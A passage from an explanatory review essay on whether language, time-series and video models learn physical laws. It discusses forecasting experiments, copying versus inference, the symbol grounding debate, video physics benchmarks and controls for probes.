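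For a single forecast, they sampled about 20 continuations and took the median at each step. The model's digit probabilities also give a full probability distribution for the next value. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 10 and have two decimal places, so that 347 stands for 3.47. If the model gives 3 a probability of 0.8 as the first digit, then 4 a probability of 0.5 and then 7 a probability of 0.3, its probability for 3.47 is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.12. Repeating this calculation for every three-digit number gives the whole distribution.

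On benchmarks of 29 datasets, the language models came first or second against purpose-built forecasting methods. Gruver and colleagues attribute this to the models' preference for simple, repetitive continuations, which suits series that repeat yearly. GPT-4 could do worse than GPT-3, partly because of how it splits numbers into tokens.

### Scoring against the true rule

Nobody knows the exact rule behind a series such as monthly wine sales, so those benchmarks can only score the forecasts. Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, simulated systems with known rules. (This Liu is not the author of the orbit experiments.) They gave series of up to about 1,000 values, with no other text, to the 13-billion-weight LLaMA-2 and compared its probabilities for the next value with the true probabilities. They ran each system ten times.

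| System | Rule for the next value | Error as the series grows |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | A random table gives the probability of each state after each other state | Keeps falling |
| Logistic map | x becomes 3.9·x(1 − x) | Keeps falling |
| Noisy logistic map | The same, after a small random change to x | Keeps falling |
| Lorenz system | Three coupled equations from a model of convection, with only one variable shown | Keeps falling |
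| Brownian motion | The last value plus a random step | Levels off after about 100 values |
| Geometric Brownian motion | The same, with steps proportional to the last value | Levels off after about 100 values |

For the systems with randomness, they measured the error by the Bhattacharyya distance between the true distribution p and the predicted one p̃:

D = −ln ∫ √(p(x) p̃(x)) dx.

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical. If a coin is fair and the model gives heads a probability of 0.7, the distance is about 0.02. For the systems without randomness, the measure was the squared difference between the true next value and the average of the predicted distribution.

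In four of the six systems, the error roughly followed a power law, N^−α, where N is the number of values seen so far and α varies by system, so each doubling of the series divided the error by roughly the same factor. Memorisation can't explain this, because a thousand three-digit values can form about 10^3000 different series, far more than could appear in LLaMA-2's training text of about 10^12 tokens.

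LLaMA-2 also captured how uncertain the next value was. In the noisy logistic map, a small change to x is multiplied by about 3.9(1 − 2x) in the next value. The change has almost no effect near x = 0.5, but at x = 0.3 it grows by a factor of 1.56. LLaMA-2's predictions were more spread out where the map magnifies noise and narrower where it dampens it. The measured match is slightly better than it would otherwise be, because Liu, Boullé and colleagues first sharpened the model's probabilities by the amount that gave the best match.

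*Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) extended the method to quantities that vary across space as well as time, such as the temperature along a metal rod. Accuracy again improved with a longer history, and errors built up over many steps. But accuracy fell when the researchers described the same system on a finer grid. A finer grid normally makes a simulator more accurate, so the language models were probably not making predictions the way a simulator does.

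### What a power law requires

The paper's title claims more than these results show. The rule of a Markov chain is a table of probabilities, and one can estimate it by counting which state followed which. If a chain has k states and one of them has come up n times, the expected distance between the true probabilities and the estimated ones is about

D ≈ (k − 1)/(8n).

In a four-state chain of 1,000 steps, each state appears about 250 times, so counting gives an error of about 0.0015, which halves when the chain doubles in length. Counting alone therefore produces a power law. Liu, Boullé and colleagues ran a program that counts pairs of states and found that its error curve resembled the language model's. Counting also becomes harder when there are more pairs to count, and with nine or more states, the errors of even the 70-billion-weight LLaMA-2 largely stopped falling.

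Brownian motion is more revealing because every step comes from the same distribution, wherever the path happens to be. A forecaster that had inferred this rule would use old steps as well as recent ones, so ten times as many steps should cut its error about tenfold. The model's error levels off instead. Liu, Boullé and colleagues suggest that this happens because the path wanders away from its earlier values and the model then ignores the older data. The model did learn that the steps have a bell-shaped distribution, and that in geometric Brownian motion they grow with the value, but it apparently learned this only from recent steps.

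### Copying what came next

*Context parroting* (Zhang and Gilpin, 2025) describes a rival explanation for good forecasts: the model may copy from its context. Zhang and Gilpin had noticed that Chronos, a network trained on numerical series, often does this, and they turned the strategy into an algorithm. It takes the last D values, finds the most similar earlier run of D values, and copies whatever followed. If it reaches the end of the series, it repeats the copied stretch. By Takens's theorem, a run of several values can stand in for the full state of the system.

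Take the logistic map, started at 0.300. Its first six values are

0.300, 0.819, 0.578, 0.951, 0.181, 0.578.

With D = 1, the algorithm looks for the earlier value closest to the final 0.578, finds the third value, and copies the values that follow it: 0.951, 0.181, 0.578. The true continuation is 0.951, 0.181, 0.579, so the copy is off by only 0.001 in the last value, even though the algorithm has no formula for the map. But the copy then repeats these three values forever, while small differences in this system grow. At the third, sixth, ninth and twelfth steps, the copy gives 0.578, while the true values are 0.579, 0.583, 0.607 and 0.735.

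Someone who knew the form of the law could calculate its constant from the first two values, as 0.819/(0.300 × 0.700) = 3.9, and would predict the same next value as the algorithm. The two methods give different answers when the last value is unlike any earlier one. If it were 0.720 instead of 0.578, the closest earlier value would be 0.819, so the algorithm would copy 0.578, but the law gives 3.9 × 0.720 × 0.280 = 0.786.

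This difference is harder to see in a longer series. Among 1,000 values of the map, the closest match to the current value is usually within about a thousandth of it, so copying becomes very accurate for one step. Zhang and Gilpin show that the error of copying also follows a power law in the length of the series, with an exponent of about −1/d, where d is the dimension of the set of states that the system keeps returning to. Halving the error therefore takes about twice the data if the states lie along a curve, and four times the data if they fill a surface. Across many chaotic systems, the measured exponents agreed well with this prediction (rank correlation of about 0.85).

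The power law that Liu, Boullé and colleagues found is therefore no evidence against copying. But LLaMA-2 may not copy, since Zhang and Gilpin tested only time-series models, which learn from large collections of numerical series, and conjecture that their findings extend to language models. One could test this conjecture using the exponents. The 2024 experiments used squared error for systems without randomness, so if LLaMA-2 copies, the exponent for those systems should be about −2/d, or roughly −2 for the logistic map and −1 for the Lorenz system, until rounding limits further improvement.

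Language models contain parts that could copy from a prompt. One such part of a transformer, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. In 2025, *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* tested these heads by switching them off while models predicted made-up token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. This is good evidence that models need copying heads to pick up a pattern from a prompt, though these sequences did not come from a physical system.

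### Where copying and inference part

Zhang and Gilpin compared their copying algorithm with six time-series models on 135 chaotic systems. With 512 values of context, the algorithm forecast better than all six models and used about a millionth of the computation Chronos did. Several of the models' forecasts soon drifted towards the average and stopped oscillating. They conclude that a model that can't beat copying "arguably has failed to learn the underlying physics".

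A model can beat copying without learning the law. Chronos did so on short series, perhaps by continuing the local trend. *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026) describes a strategy between copying and inferring equations. It trained a small transformer on one system and tested it on another. The network seems to have used its context to estimate a transfer operator, which describes how a probability distribution over states changes over time. A forecaster can estimate this operator without an equation, by drawing on many earlier passages instead of only the closest one.

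Chaotic systems never repeat exactly, but they repeatedly come close, so a system that changes steadily is a better test. Suppose friction makes each swing of a pendulum 90 percent as wide as the last, so that successive swings measure 10, 9 and 8.1 centimetres. The next will measure 7.29, but the copying algorithm predicts 8.1, because it matches the last swing to the 9 and copies the value that followed it.

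*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) used a similarly misleading series, a wave that first grows and then shrinks. Chronos matched the end of the series to a stretch near the beginning and copied the growth that had followed. A later version, Chronos-Bolt, relied on the recent past and did much better. When the researchers removed the growing part, there was no growth to copy, and both models showed some ability to continue the shrinking.

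A program could pass even this test by copying the ratios between swings instead of their sizes. The most direct test is to change a parameter or an outside influence and compare the forecast with the true effect. If the constant of the logistic map dropped from 3.9 to 3.5 after the sixth value above, the next value would be 0.854 instead of 0.951. A forecaster can't know this unless the prompt contains information about the change, so the researcher has to supply either a history produced with the new parameter or the future values of the outside influence.

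### Energy in the activations

In *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) looked for physical quantities inside a language model while it forecast motion. They simulated three masses joined in a row by two springs and gave a Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights between 32 and 512 past positions of each mass. They also told the model what the numbers represented, which the earlier studies did not. The model then predicted the third mass's position for 32 steps, receiving the true positions of the other two at every step. Its forecasts improved with a longer history.

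Song and colleagues computed how strongly each of the model's 5,120 activation components at a given layer correlated with the system's energy and other quantities. The correlations with kinetic and potential energy were strongest in the middle layers. They grew with the length of the history and were higher for successful forecasts than for failed ones. Song and colleagues also tried sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent each set of activations as a combination of a few features, and found much the same pattern.

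The result for total energy is weaker than it looks. Without friction, total energy stays constant, so the 20 trajectories in each group supply only 20 different values. If the components varied independently between trajectories and stayed steady within them, the best of 5,120 would reach a correlation of about 0.7 by chance. Song and colleagues found much lower correlations with random numbers than with energy, but the comparison is fair only if each trajectory keeps one random number throughout. This objection applies less to kinetic and potential energy, which change from step to step. But a component that tracks how fast the digits are changing would correlate with kinetic energy without representing energy itself.

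The task may not require energy either. No outside force acts on the three masses, so their total momentum P is constant and

m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + m₃x₃ = C + Pt,

where C is another constant. Since the model receives x₁ and x₂ at every step, it can in principle find x₃ from a linear formula with four constants fitted to the history. It would need no forces, springs or energy. Having the model predict all three positions would close this shortcut.

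Song and colleagues examined whether the energy-related components affect the model's predictions by multiplying each activation by the gradient of the output. This product estimates how much a small proportional change in the activation would alter the probability of the predicted digits. In successful forecasts, components more strongly correlated with energy tended to have larger estimated effects in the middle layers, but there was no such tendency for position. The comparison with failed forecasts is less informative because those had mostly collapsed to a nearly constant value.

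This is suggestive, but it is a correlation between two properties of the components. A component that correlates with energy can affect the forecast because of something else it encodes. Song and colleagues did not edit the activations because they found it unclear how to construct a direction that changes a continuous physical quantity in the model. Kantamneni and colleagues had made roughly similar edits in small transformers trained on a single spring. According to the physics, an edit that doubled the represented energy of the vibration should make the forecast swings about 1.41 times as wide without changing their timing.

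The correlations also peaked at different layers and reached different strengths in Gemma 3 than in Ministral 3. Song and colleagues can't say why, since the two model families differ in many ways.

### Changing the system

Researchers have tested changed parameters and inputs more thoroughly on specialised time-series models than on language models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a review, finds that current evidence does not establish that language models extrapolate numbers better than specialised models. But over long periods, the specialised models mostly settle on a constant value or repeat their context in a cycle, according to *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026).

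*Dynamical Parameters* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on thirteen kinds of series, using pairs of histories that had the same random noise but differed in one parameter, such as the slope of a trend or the frequency of an oscillation. In 42 of 63 combinations of model and parameter, a linear probe recovered the parameter almost as well as a reference method that knew the type of series and its noise. But when the parameter changed, at the median the models' forecasts changed in the right way only 0.46 times as much as the reference forecasts did. When the slope changed, three models' forecasts moved in the wrong direction.

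Yang and colleagues then edited the activations. For each history, they calculated the small edit that should change the forecast as the new parameter value would, and the edited models produced nearly the right forecasts. The later layers can therefore produce the correct response. But the edits were calculated from the desired forecast, so they don't show that the models normally use those directions. Changing the parameter in the input often moved the activations in a different direction. The experiments thus directly tested whether time-series models use a quantity that can be decoded from their activations, a question that many of the probe studies on language models leave open.

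Won (2026) changed an outside influence instead. In *Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models*, he simulated systems under a varying push, gave each model 1,024 past values of the push and the response, and asked for two forecasts with different future pushes. If Δy is the true difference between the two outcomes and Δŷ the predicted one, the error is

E = ‖Δŷ − Δy‖ / ‖Δy‖,

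which is 0 for a perfect answer and 1 for a forecast that ignores the change. Two of the three models, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS, scored about 1 on every system. Their standard way of reading the push links each value only to the response at the same moment, so it can't represent an effect that builds up over time.

Chronos-2 did respond. Its forecasts correlated at 0.78 with the truth and only 0.16 with what copying would have produced, so the copying explanation does not fit this newer model. But it predicted only 33% to 80% of the true effect. The table compares it with the best of several classical methods that fit an equation to the same data, which Won chose after seeing the results. This favours the classical methods.

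| System | Chronos-2 | Chronos-2 after fine-tuning | Best classical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed, gradual response | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| One oscillating mass | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Two coupled masses | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Nonlinear spring | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Two filters with a distortion between them | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Dry friction | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The original model remained inaccurate even with more data. For the single mass, its error was still 0.57 with 8,192 past values, while a classical method reached 0.02 with 256. Oddly, adding random noise to the past responses nearly halved the model's error on this system, although it made the classical method worse.

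The fine-tuning took 26 minutes and used 3,000 simulated series in which a varying push acts on a system. None of them involved dry friction, yet the error on friction also halved. Won concludes that the weakness came mainly from the model's training data, since the same network could do much better. However, the fine-tuned model became somewhat worse at forecasting series without an outside influence, and the classical methods remained clearly better on three of four real machines and circuits.

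## Does training on physical data answer the objection that text lacks grounding?

The time-series networks that Won tested learned from numbers instead of words, and they still predicted too small an effect from a push, or none. An old objection to language models is that a system trained only on text cannot connect its words to the things they stand for. Philosophers call this connection grounding when it does not run through other symbols. The failure of networks trained directly on motion is limited evidence that predictors miss physical laws for reasons beyond a lack of grounding, because most of these networks lack grounding too.

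### A dictionary and an octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The symbol grounding problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer program could have a meaning of their own, apart from the one people read into them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Someone who knows no Chinese would look up a character and find only more characters, and looking those up would lead to still more. This person could eventually learn to predict which characters appear in which definitions and still not know which one means "horse".

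Harnad's solution is that some words must be tied to an ability to pick things out by the senses, such as telling a horse from a cow. People can then learn other words from descriptions. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes". In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad calls the sensory kind of grounding direct and the verbal kind indirect. He therefore accepts that people learn a great deal from text, but only if some of their words are already grounded.

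Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply a similar argument to language models. Two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict the messages so well that it can cut in and answer in place of one islander. It manages small talk, but then the other islander, who is facing a bear and has only a few sticks, asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it cannot work out what would help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning", where meaning is the relation between a linguistic form and what the speaker intends to communicate.

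The prediction about the bear has not held up. Current chatbots give sensible answers to such questions, presumably because people have written so much about bears and sticks. But the objection doesn't depend on the octopus giving a bad answer. More messages would only give it more symbols defined by other symbols, and even if it assembled good advice from other people's descriptions, it would still have no contact with bears. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still presents the problem in these terms and states that text is as ungrounded as any other symbols.

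### Taking the text away

The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits seems to offer a test of the objection that text lacks grounding. Its training data contained coordinates and no text, yet after fine-tuning it did not extrapolate according to Newton's law. If text had been the only obstacle, training on coordinates should have been enough for the model to do so.

This refutes the simplest version of the grounding explanation, but it does not show that grounding is irrelevant, because grounding could be necessary without being sufficient. The orbit transformer had other problems, such as coordinate bins that hid the geometry of space, and these could have made it fail whether or not grounding matters.

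Removing the text also probably supplied no grounding, because the bins start out unrelated to one another, as Liu and colleagues point out. If someone had first renumbered the bins at random, a planet moving steadily to the right might have gone from token 17 to token 5,903 to token 244, and the transformer would have faced exactly the same task. It can learn which bins are adjacent only from how the tokens occur together in its input. This is the same problem as Harnad's dictionary, with numbers in place of Chinese characters, so Harnad could have predicted the failure.

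Continuous coordinates are a little closer to what Harnad wanted. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), his account begins with "iconic" representations, analogue copies of what reaches the senses, in which similar things produce similar inputs. Coordinates entered as ordinary numbers have this property. But they still don't determine what they are coordinates of. A light electric charge circling a heavy one of opposite sign has the acceleration

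a = k q₁q₂ / (m r²),

where q₁ and q₂ are the sizes of the charges, m is the mass of the lighter one and k is a constant. If one ignores the energy that the charge radiates, its path is the same ellipse as a planet's, and with suitable units the two sets of numbers are identical. No network could tell from them whether it was learning about planets or charges, but it could learn the inverse-square law equally well from either.

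The simulated planets have a further weakness as a source of grounding because the data did not come from real planets. A program calculated the positions from Newton's law, and the people who wrote it had learned the law from books. The data therefore depended on text indirectly, even though it contained none.

These difficulties arise because grounding a symbol is different from learning a law. Grounding concerns reference, or which things a symbol stands for. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) describes Harnad's version of the symbol grounding problem as "focused on physical reference". Learning a law concerns structure, or how quantities depend on one another. Someone can have either without the other. Kepler could refer to Mars without knowing the law that explained why it moved as it did, and a student can solve the equation above without being told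 what the letters stand for.

For this reason, a success on ungrounded data is more informative than a failure. Othello-GPT received only arbitrary names for squares and came to represent the board, and models trained on text alone have recovered part of the structure of colour. These results show that a network can learn structure without the kind of contact Harnad asked for, though not that its symbols refer to anything. The premise that language models' words are ungrounded is therefore not enough to show that they cannot learn the laws of physics.

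### Replies to the objection

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject the claim that language models lack meaning. Piantadosi and Hill, in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. "Perpetual motion machine", for example, has a meaning although it refers to nothing. On this view, one can tell whether a network has meanings only from how its internal states relate to one another, not from what it was trained on.

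On this account, a network has the concept of force only if its representation of force depends on mass and distance in the right way, which researchers can check with physics experiments. The planets and charges are a problem for the account, though, because gravity and electrical attraction play the same role in a system of two bodies. A defender can answer that a larger set of concepts would distinguish them, because charges also repel.

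Mandelkern and Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that a language model's words may refer even if the model receives nothing but strings. They draw on a tradition in philosophy which holds that a name can refer to someone through a chain of speakers, whatever the latest speaker knows. A person who has only overheard the name "Feynman", and knows only that he was a physicist, can still ask who Feynman was and mean Feynman. The text used to train language models comes from speakers in such chains, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for reference.

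If they are right, the language model, rather than the orbit transformer, has the better claim to be grounded. Its use of the word "Mars" derives from people who looked at Mars, while the orbit transformer's training data describe ten million invented solar systems.

Harnad had aimed his argument at programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Mollo and Millière argue that the same problem arises for networks that compute with vectors, but that some language models can overcome it. They separate reference from other things people call grounding, such as links to the senses or agreement between speakers. Roughly, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and the system came to use the state because it carries that information. Fine-tuning on human judgements can establish this kind of reference, because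 it rewards answers for being right about the world and not only for being likely text. They argue that having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

This last claim, which is about reference, is controversial. Researchers have tested the separate question of whether a camera helps a network learn physical laws.

### Balls at unfamiliar speeds

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on simulated videos of coloured balls that moved at constant speed, collided, or fell in a curve. These networks produce a video by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Each received the first three frames of a clip, enough to work out the balls' speeds, and generated the other 29.

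In training, the balls had a radius of 0.7 to 1.5 units and a speed of 1 to 4. The tests included new combinations within these ranges, and balls that were smaller, larger, slower (0 to 0.8) or faster (4.5 to 6). The table gives the average error in speed for a single ball that should keep moving at the same speed. The first row is the error from measuring speed in the true videos.

| Source of the video | Inside the training range | Outside |
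|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Network with 90 million weights | 0.014 | 0.358 |
| Network with 310 million weights | 0.012 | 0.427 |
| Stable Video Diffusion, fine-tuned | 0.051 | 0.908 |

An error of 0.427 is less than a tenth of the speed of the fast balls, but more than half the speed of any of the slow ones. Neither a hundred times as many training videos nor earlier training on ordinary video, which Stable Video Diffusion had received, reliably reduced the error. A network that had learned the simple law that a ball left alone keeps its speed would do equally well at any speed.

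Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks imitate the closest training example. When they trained a network only on speeds near 1 and near 4 and showed it a ball moving at a speed in between, the ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of the two groups. Training on more of the speeds in between largely fixed this. In another experiment, they trained on speeds of 2.5 to 4. When the training set also contained mirror images of the videos, some slow balls reversed direction after the third frame. This is probably the same effect, because the mirror images add velocities from −4 to −2.5, so a slow ball falls into a wide gap between the two ranges and can end up on either side.

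How close a new object is to the training data depends on its pixels. Networks trained on red balls and blue squares turned blue balls into blue squares and red squares into red balls in all 1,400 tests. Kang and colleagues suggest this happens because changing an object's colour alters nearly all its pixels, while changing a ball into a square alters only the corners. When they used a ring, which takes more pixel changes to reshape, the preference for colour disappeared.

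The networks did much better at combining familiar things. In a harder simulation, each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, such as jars, bars and balls, that fell and collided. When the number of combinations used in training rose from 6 to 60 of the 70 possible, the share of the network's videos of new combinations that people judged physically abnormal fell from 67 percent to 10 percent. A network of this kind can be useful without having learned the physical law, provided its training covers most of the situations it will be used for.

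Kang and colleagues also tried something close to Harnad's proposal to connect words to perception. They gave networks the starting state of each collision, in numbers or in sentences, along with the frames. Neither helped inside the training range. Outside it, the numbers increased the errors slightly and the sentences increased them a lot.

The failure may have little to do with physics. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) describes an image model trained to draw between two and seven circles. It drew all of those numbers correctly, and usually one, eight and nine as well, but when asked for none it almost always drew some. Another model drew circles that became squarer as the requested size went beyond its training range. Diffusion models seem to extrapolate poorly in general, so the ball experiments can't show that video itself is too poor a source for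 learning physical laws.

### Real objects on film

The balls in Kang's study were simulated, as the planets were. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed real events for a benchmark called Physics-IQ. It has 66 scenarios, each filmed twice from three angles, for 396 videos in total. In one scenario, a row of dominoes falls with a rubber duck standing in the middle of the row. A model receives either up to three seconds of video or only the last frame of that video, and generates the next five seconds.

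The score combines where, when, and how much things move with how closely the pixels match. It is scaled so that two takes of the same real event would get 100. VideoPoet came first among eight models with 29.5, and Sora came last with 10.0. Yet Sora's videos looked the most real. Asked to pick the generated video from a pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro was right only 55.6 percent of the time for Sora, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Another example shows that individual frames can look fine even when the event is wrong. One model, shown a burning match being lowered into water, produced a candle for the match to light.

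The score is a harsh measure of physics. For movement, it divides the area where both videos show motion by the area where either does. A square object that is half its own width out of place in every frame gets 1/3, even if its motion follows Newton's laws exactly. Motamed and colleagues acknowledge that camera movements and cuts, which Sora often added, also lower the score. A score of 10 therefore doesn't mean that Sora got a tenth of the physics right.

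The models date from 2024 or earlier. The survey *World Models* (2026) still finds that video generators reproduce regularities such as objects falling and liquids flowing, but "do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints". *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) raises a further doubt about cases where the user describes the event in words, since an apple may fall only because the prompt mentioned the fall. Physics-IQ limits this problem by describing only the opening of each scene.

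Researchers have also tried to teach video models physics after their initial training. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) uses rewards based on Newton's laws and tests the model on ranges of speeds and angles left out of training. If this works, it will show that video models can follow the laws, but partly because people wrote those laws into the reward.

### Measuring surprise

The best result for learning from video comes from V-JEPA, which Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. V-JEPA learns by predicting hidden parts of a video. It doesn't generate video, because it predicts an internal representation of the missing part instead of its pixels. This lets it leave out unpredictable detail such as the flicker of leaves. LeCun, who proposed this design, is a co-author of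 the paper.

They borrowed their test from research on infants, who look longer at impossible events. The network watches two almost identical videos. In one, for instance, a ball rolls behind a screen and comes out again, and in the other it never reappears. If f turns video frames into a representation and p predicts the representation of later frames from earlier ones, the network's "surprise" is the size of its error,

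S = ‖p(f(past)) − f(future)‖.

A model passes if S is larger for the impossible video. V-JEPA passed 98 percent of the time on one set of videos, IntPhys, and 66 and 62 percent on two others. Guessing would give 50 percent. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video still scored above 70 percent on every property tested in IntPhys.

Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, language models that also accept video, did little better than untrained networks, which seems to support the grounding objection. But VideoMAEv2, a network trained on video to predict pixels, did about as badly, so learning from video was not enough. What the network had to predict seems to have mattered more, although the two video networks also differed in their training data. The comparison with language models is even weaker evidence, because Garrido and colleagues had to ask them in words which video was impossible,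 and both models are now old.

V-JEPA's success also falls well short of showing that it learned a physical law. To detect that a ball has gone missing, a network needs to represent that objects persist, but not how fast they fall. A smaller V-JEPA scored 75 percent on violations of gravity in one set of videos and no better than untrained networks in another. It showed no significant gain for collisions or for solid objects passing through each other. A video in which gravity was 20 percent too weak would be a better test of whether the network had learned anything like g.

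Garrido and colleagues suggest that a network may have to act on objects to learn how they interact, and *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) expresses a similar doubt in its title. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) tests video networks that receive actions, such as a push on a cube, along with the images. In familiar kinds of scene, the error in the moving parts of the picture was 2.61 for a pushed rope. For cloth, that error was about 30 higher in unfamiliar configurations than in familiar ones, while the similarity of the whole picture fell by only 0.056 on a scale where 1 means identical. Most of the picture doesn't move, so a network can get the cloth badly wrong and still produce a convincing frame. These networks are also diffusion models, so their failures don't show that acting on objects wouldn't help a network of another design.

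## Which tests of law-learning survive the move to language models?

Researchers have used seven tests to find out whether a network has learned the physics behind its data. They decode the state from the network's activations, edit that state, ask about altered cases, test the network beyond the range of its training data, look for a formula in its predictions, train it on new tasks, and check whether it uses the same law for all of them. All seven tests rely on a simulator with a known state and law, so applying them to language models requires finding substitutes.

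### What each test needs

To decode a state, researchers need its true values, and for text, the values available are mostly fixed facts such as places and dates. A program that writes short stories about people moving objects between rooms can provide values that change, because it can record where everything is after each sentence. Even then, researchers may be able to decode the locations from word associations alone.

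Physical laws also predict exactly how editing a network's representation should change its output. If a network forecasts a spring's motion from its frequency, doubling the represented frequency should make the forecast oscillate twice as fast. For facts about the world, the expected effect of an edit is less precise. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) describes an experiment that erased the direction along which language models rank things by real-world quantities, such as the populations of countries. The models then compared these quantities less accurately from memory, as expected if they use the ranking, but their accuracy did not fall when they could reason in writing first. Whether an edit suggests that a representation matters can therefore depend on whether the model is allowed to reason in writing before it answers.

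Testing a model on altered cases requires a way to work out what would have happened. We can't calculate what Europe would look like if Napoleon had won at Waterloo, but some texts, such as logic puzzles, computer programs and physics problems, come with rules that a researcher can change to work out a new right answer. The test works fully for these texts, and it is easier to run than on a transformer trained on orbits because the researcher can ask the question in words. The benchmarks with altered laws of gravity work this way.

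Testing extrapolation requires knowing what the training data covered. The developers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training data, so a question that looks new may not be new to the model. Researchers can instead use models such as Pythia, whose training text is public, or fine-tune a model on data whose range they have chosen.

A formula search cannot find a law behind ordinary text, because no short law generates it. Researchers therefore have to plant a rule in the fine-tuning data and look for it afterwards. They can also ask the language model to state the rule, which is impossible with a transformer trained only on coordinates.

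Testing whether a model adapts to new tasks, or uses one law across them, requires tasks with something in common. In physics, force and acceleration depend on the same state and follow from the same law. The best substitute in text is a fact that helps answer many questions. Anyone who works out that a city is Paris can also name its country and estimate its distance from Santiago. But such a fact doesn't describe how anything changes, so it can stand in for a state but not for a law.

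| Test | What physics supplies | What ordinary text lacks | Substitute | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding the state | True values at every step | Known values that change as the text goes on | Coordinates and dates, or stories from a program that records the state | Weakened |
| Editing the state | The exact effect of the edit | A rule for the size of the effect | Comparisons, such as which city is larger or nearer | Weakened |
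| Predicting altered cases | A simulator to rerun | A rule for what would have happened | Puzzles, programs and physics problems | Whole, if the text has clear rules |
| Extrapolating | A known training range | Public training data, for most commercial models | Open training data, or fine-tuning on a chosen range | Weakened |
| Recovering a formula | A law to compare it with | A short law | A rule planted in the fine-tuning data | Not at all, except for planted rules |
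| Adapting to new tasks | Tasks that depend only on the state | An agreed state | Hidden facts, or invented worlds described in text | Weakened |
| Using one law across tasks | One law behind many quantities | A law that links the tasks | One fact that answers many questions | Weakened |

### Controls for probes

A probe can succeed by learning the task from the researcher's labels, even if the network does not represent the answer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this by comparing a probe's accuracy on a real task with its accuracy on a control task. The real task was to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always count as a verb. The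 network can't have learned these labels, which means the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

| Probe | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

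The large hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so it mostly helped the probe memorize. Selectivity can also rank layers differently than accuracy does. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to tell apart in the first layer.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its method prompts a language model instead of training a classifier on the activations, and it still predicted 74.48 percent of the random part-of-speech labels correctly. A high score on a control task may therefore be partly due to the language model, not just the probe.

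For maps of cities, this kind of control is too easy to pass. Memorising helped Hewitt and Liang's probes because most words in the test set also occurred in the training set. But a city usually appears only once in a dataset, and a probe can't predict a random position for a city that was not in its training set. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* shuffled the coordinates among the cities ten times and measured how much smaller the probe's error was with the true ones. A network that represented only each city's country would pass this test. A harder control would move all the cities in each country to a single random position. A probe that relied only on countries would do at least as well on this false map as on the real one.

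*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls of this kind on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Its probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers transplant it into another run. Early activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better with the true labels than with the shuffled ones.

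Leaving out whole countries or centuries, as Gurnee and Tegmark did, also tests whether a probe relies on groups. Comparing the model with static embeddings shows how much word associations contribute, but the comparison is fair only if the vectors are of similar size. A static embedding usually has a few hundred numbers per word, while even the smallest Llama-2 has 4,096 activations in each layer. A network with random weights that spreads its input over thousands of dimensions computes many nonlinear functions of that input, and a linear probe can combine them into quantities it could not read from the input directly. Li and colleagues therefore suggest passing the input through a random function with as many outputs as the layer has activations. If a probe fails on those outputs but succeeds on the trained network, the size of the layer can't explain the difference.

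### An unnamed city

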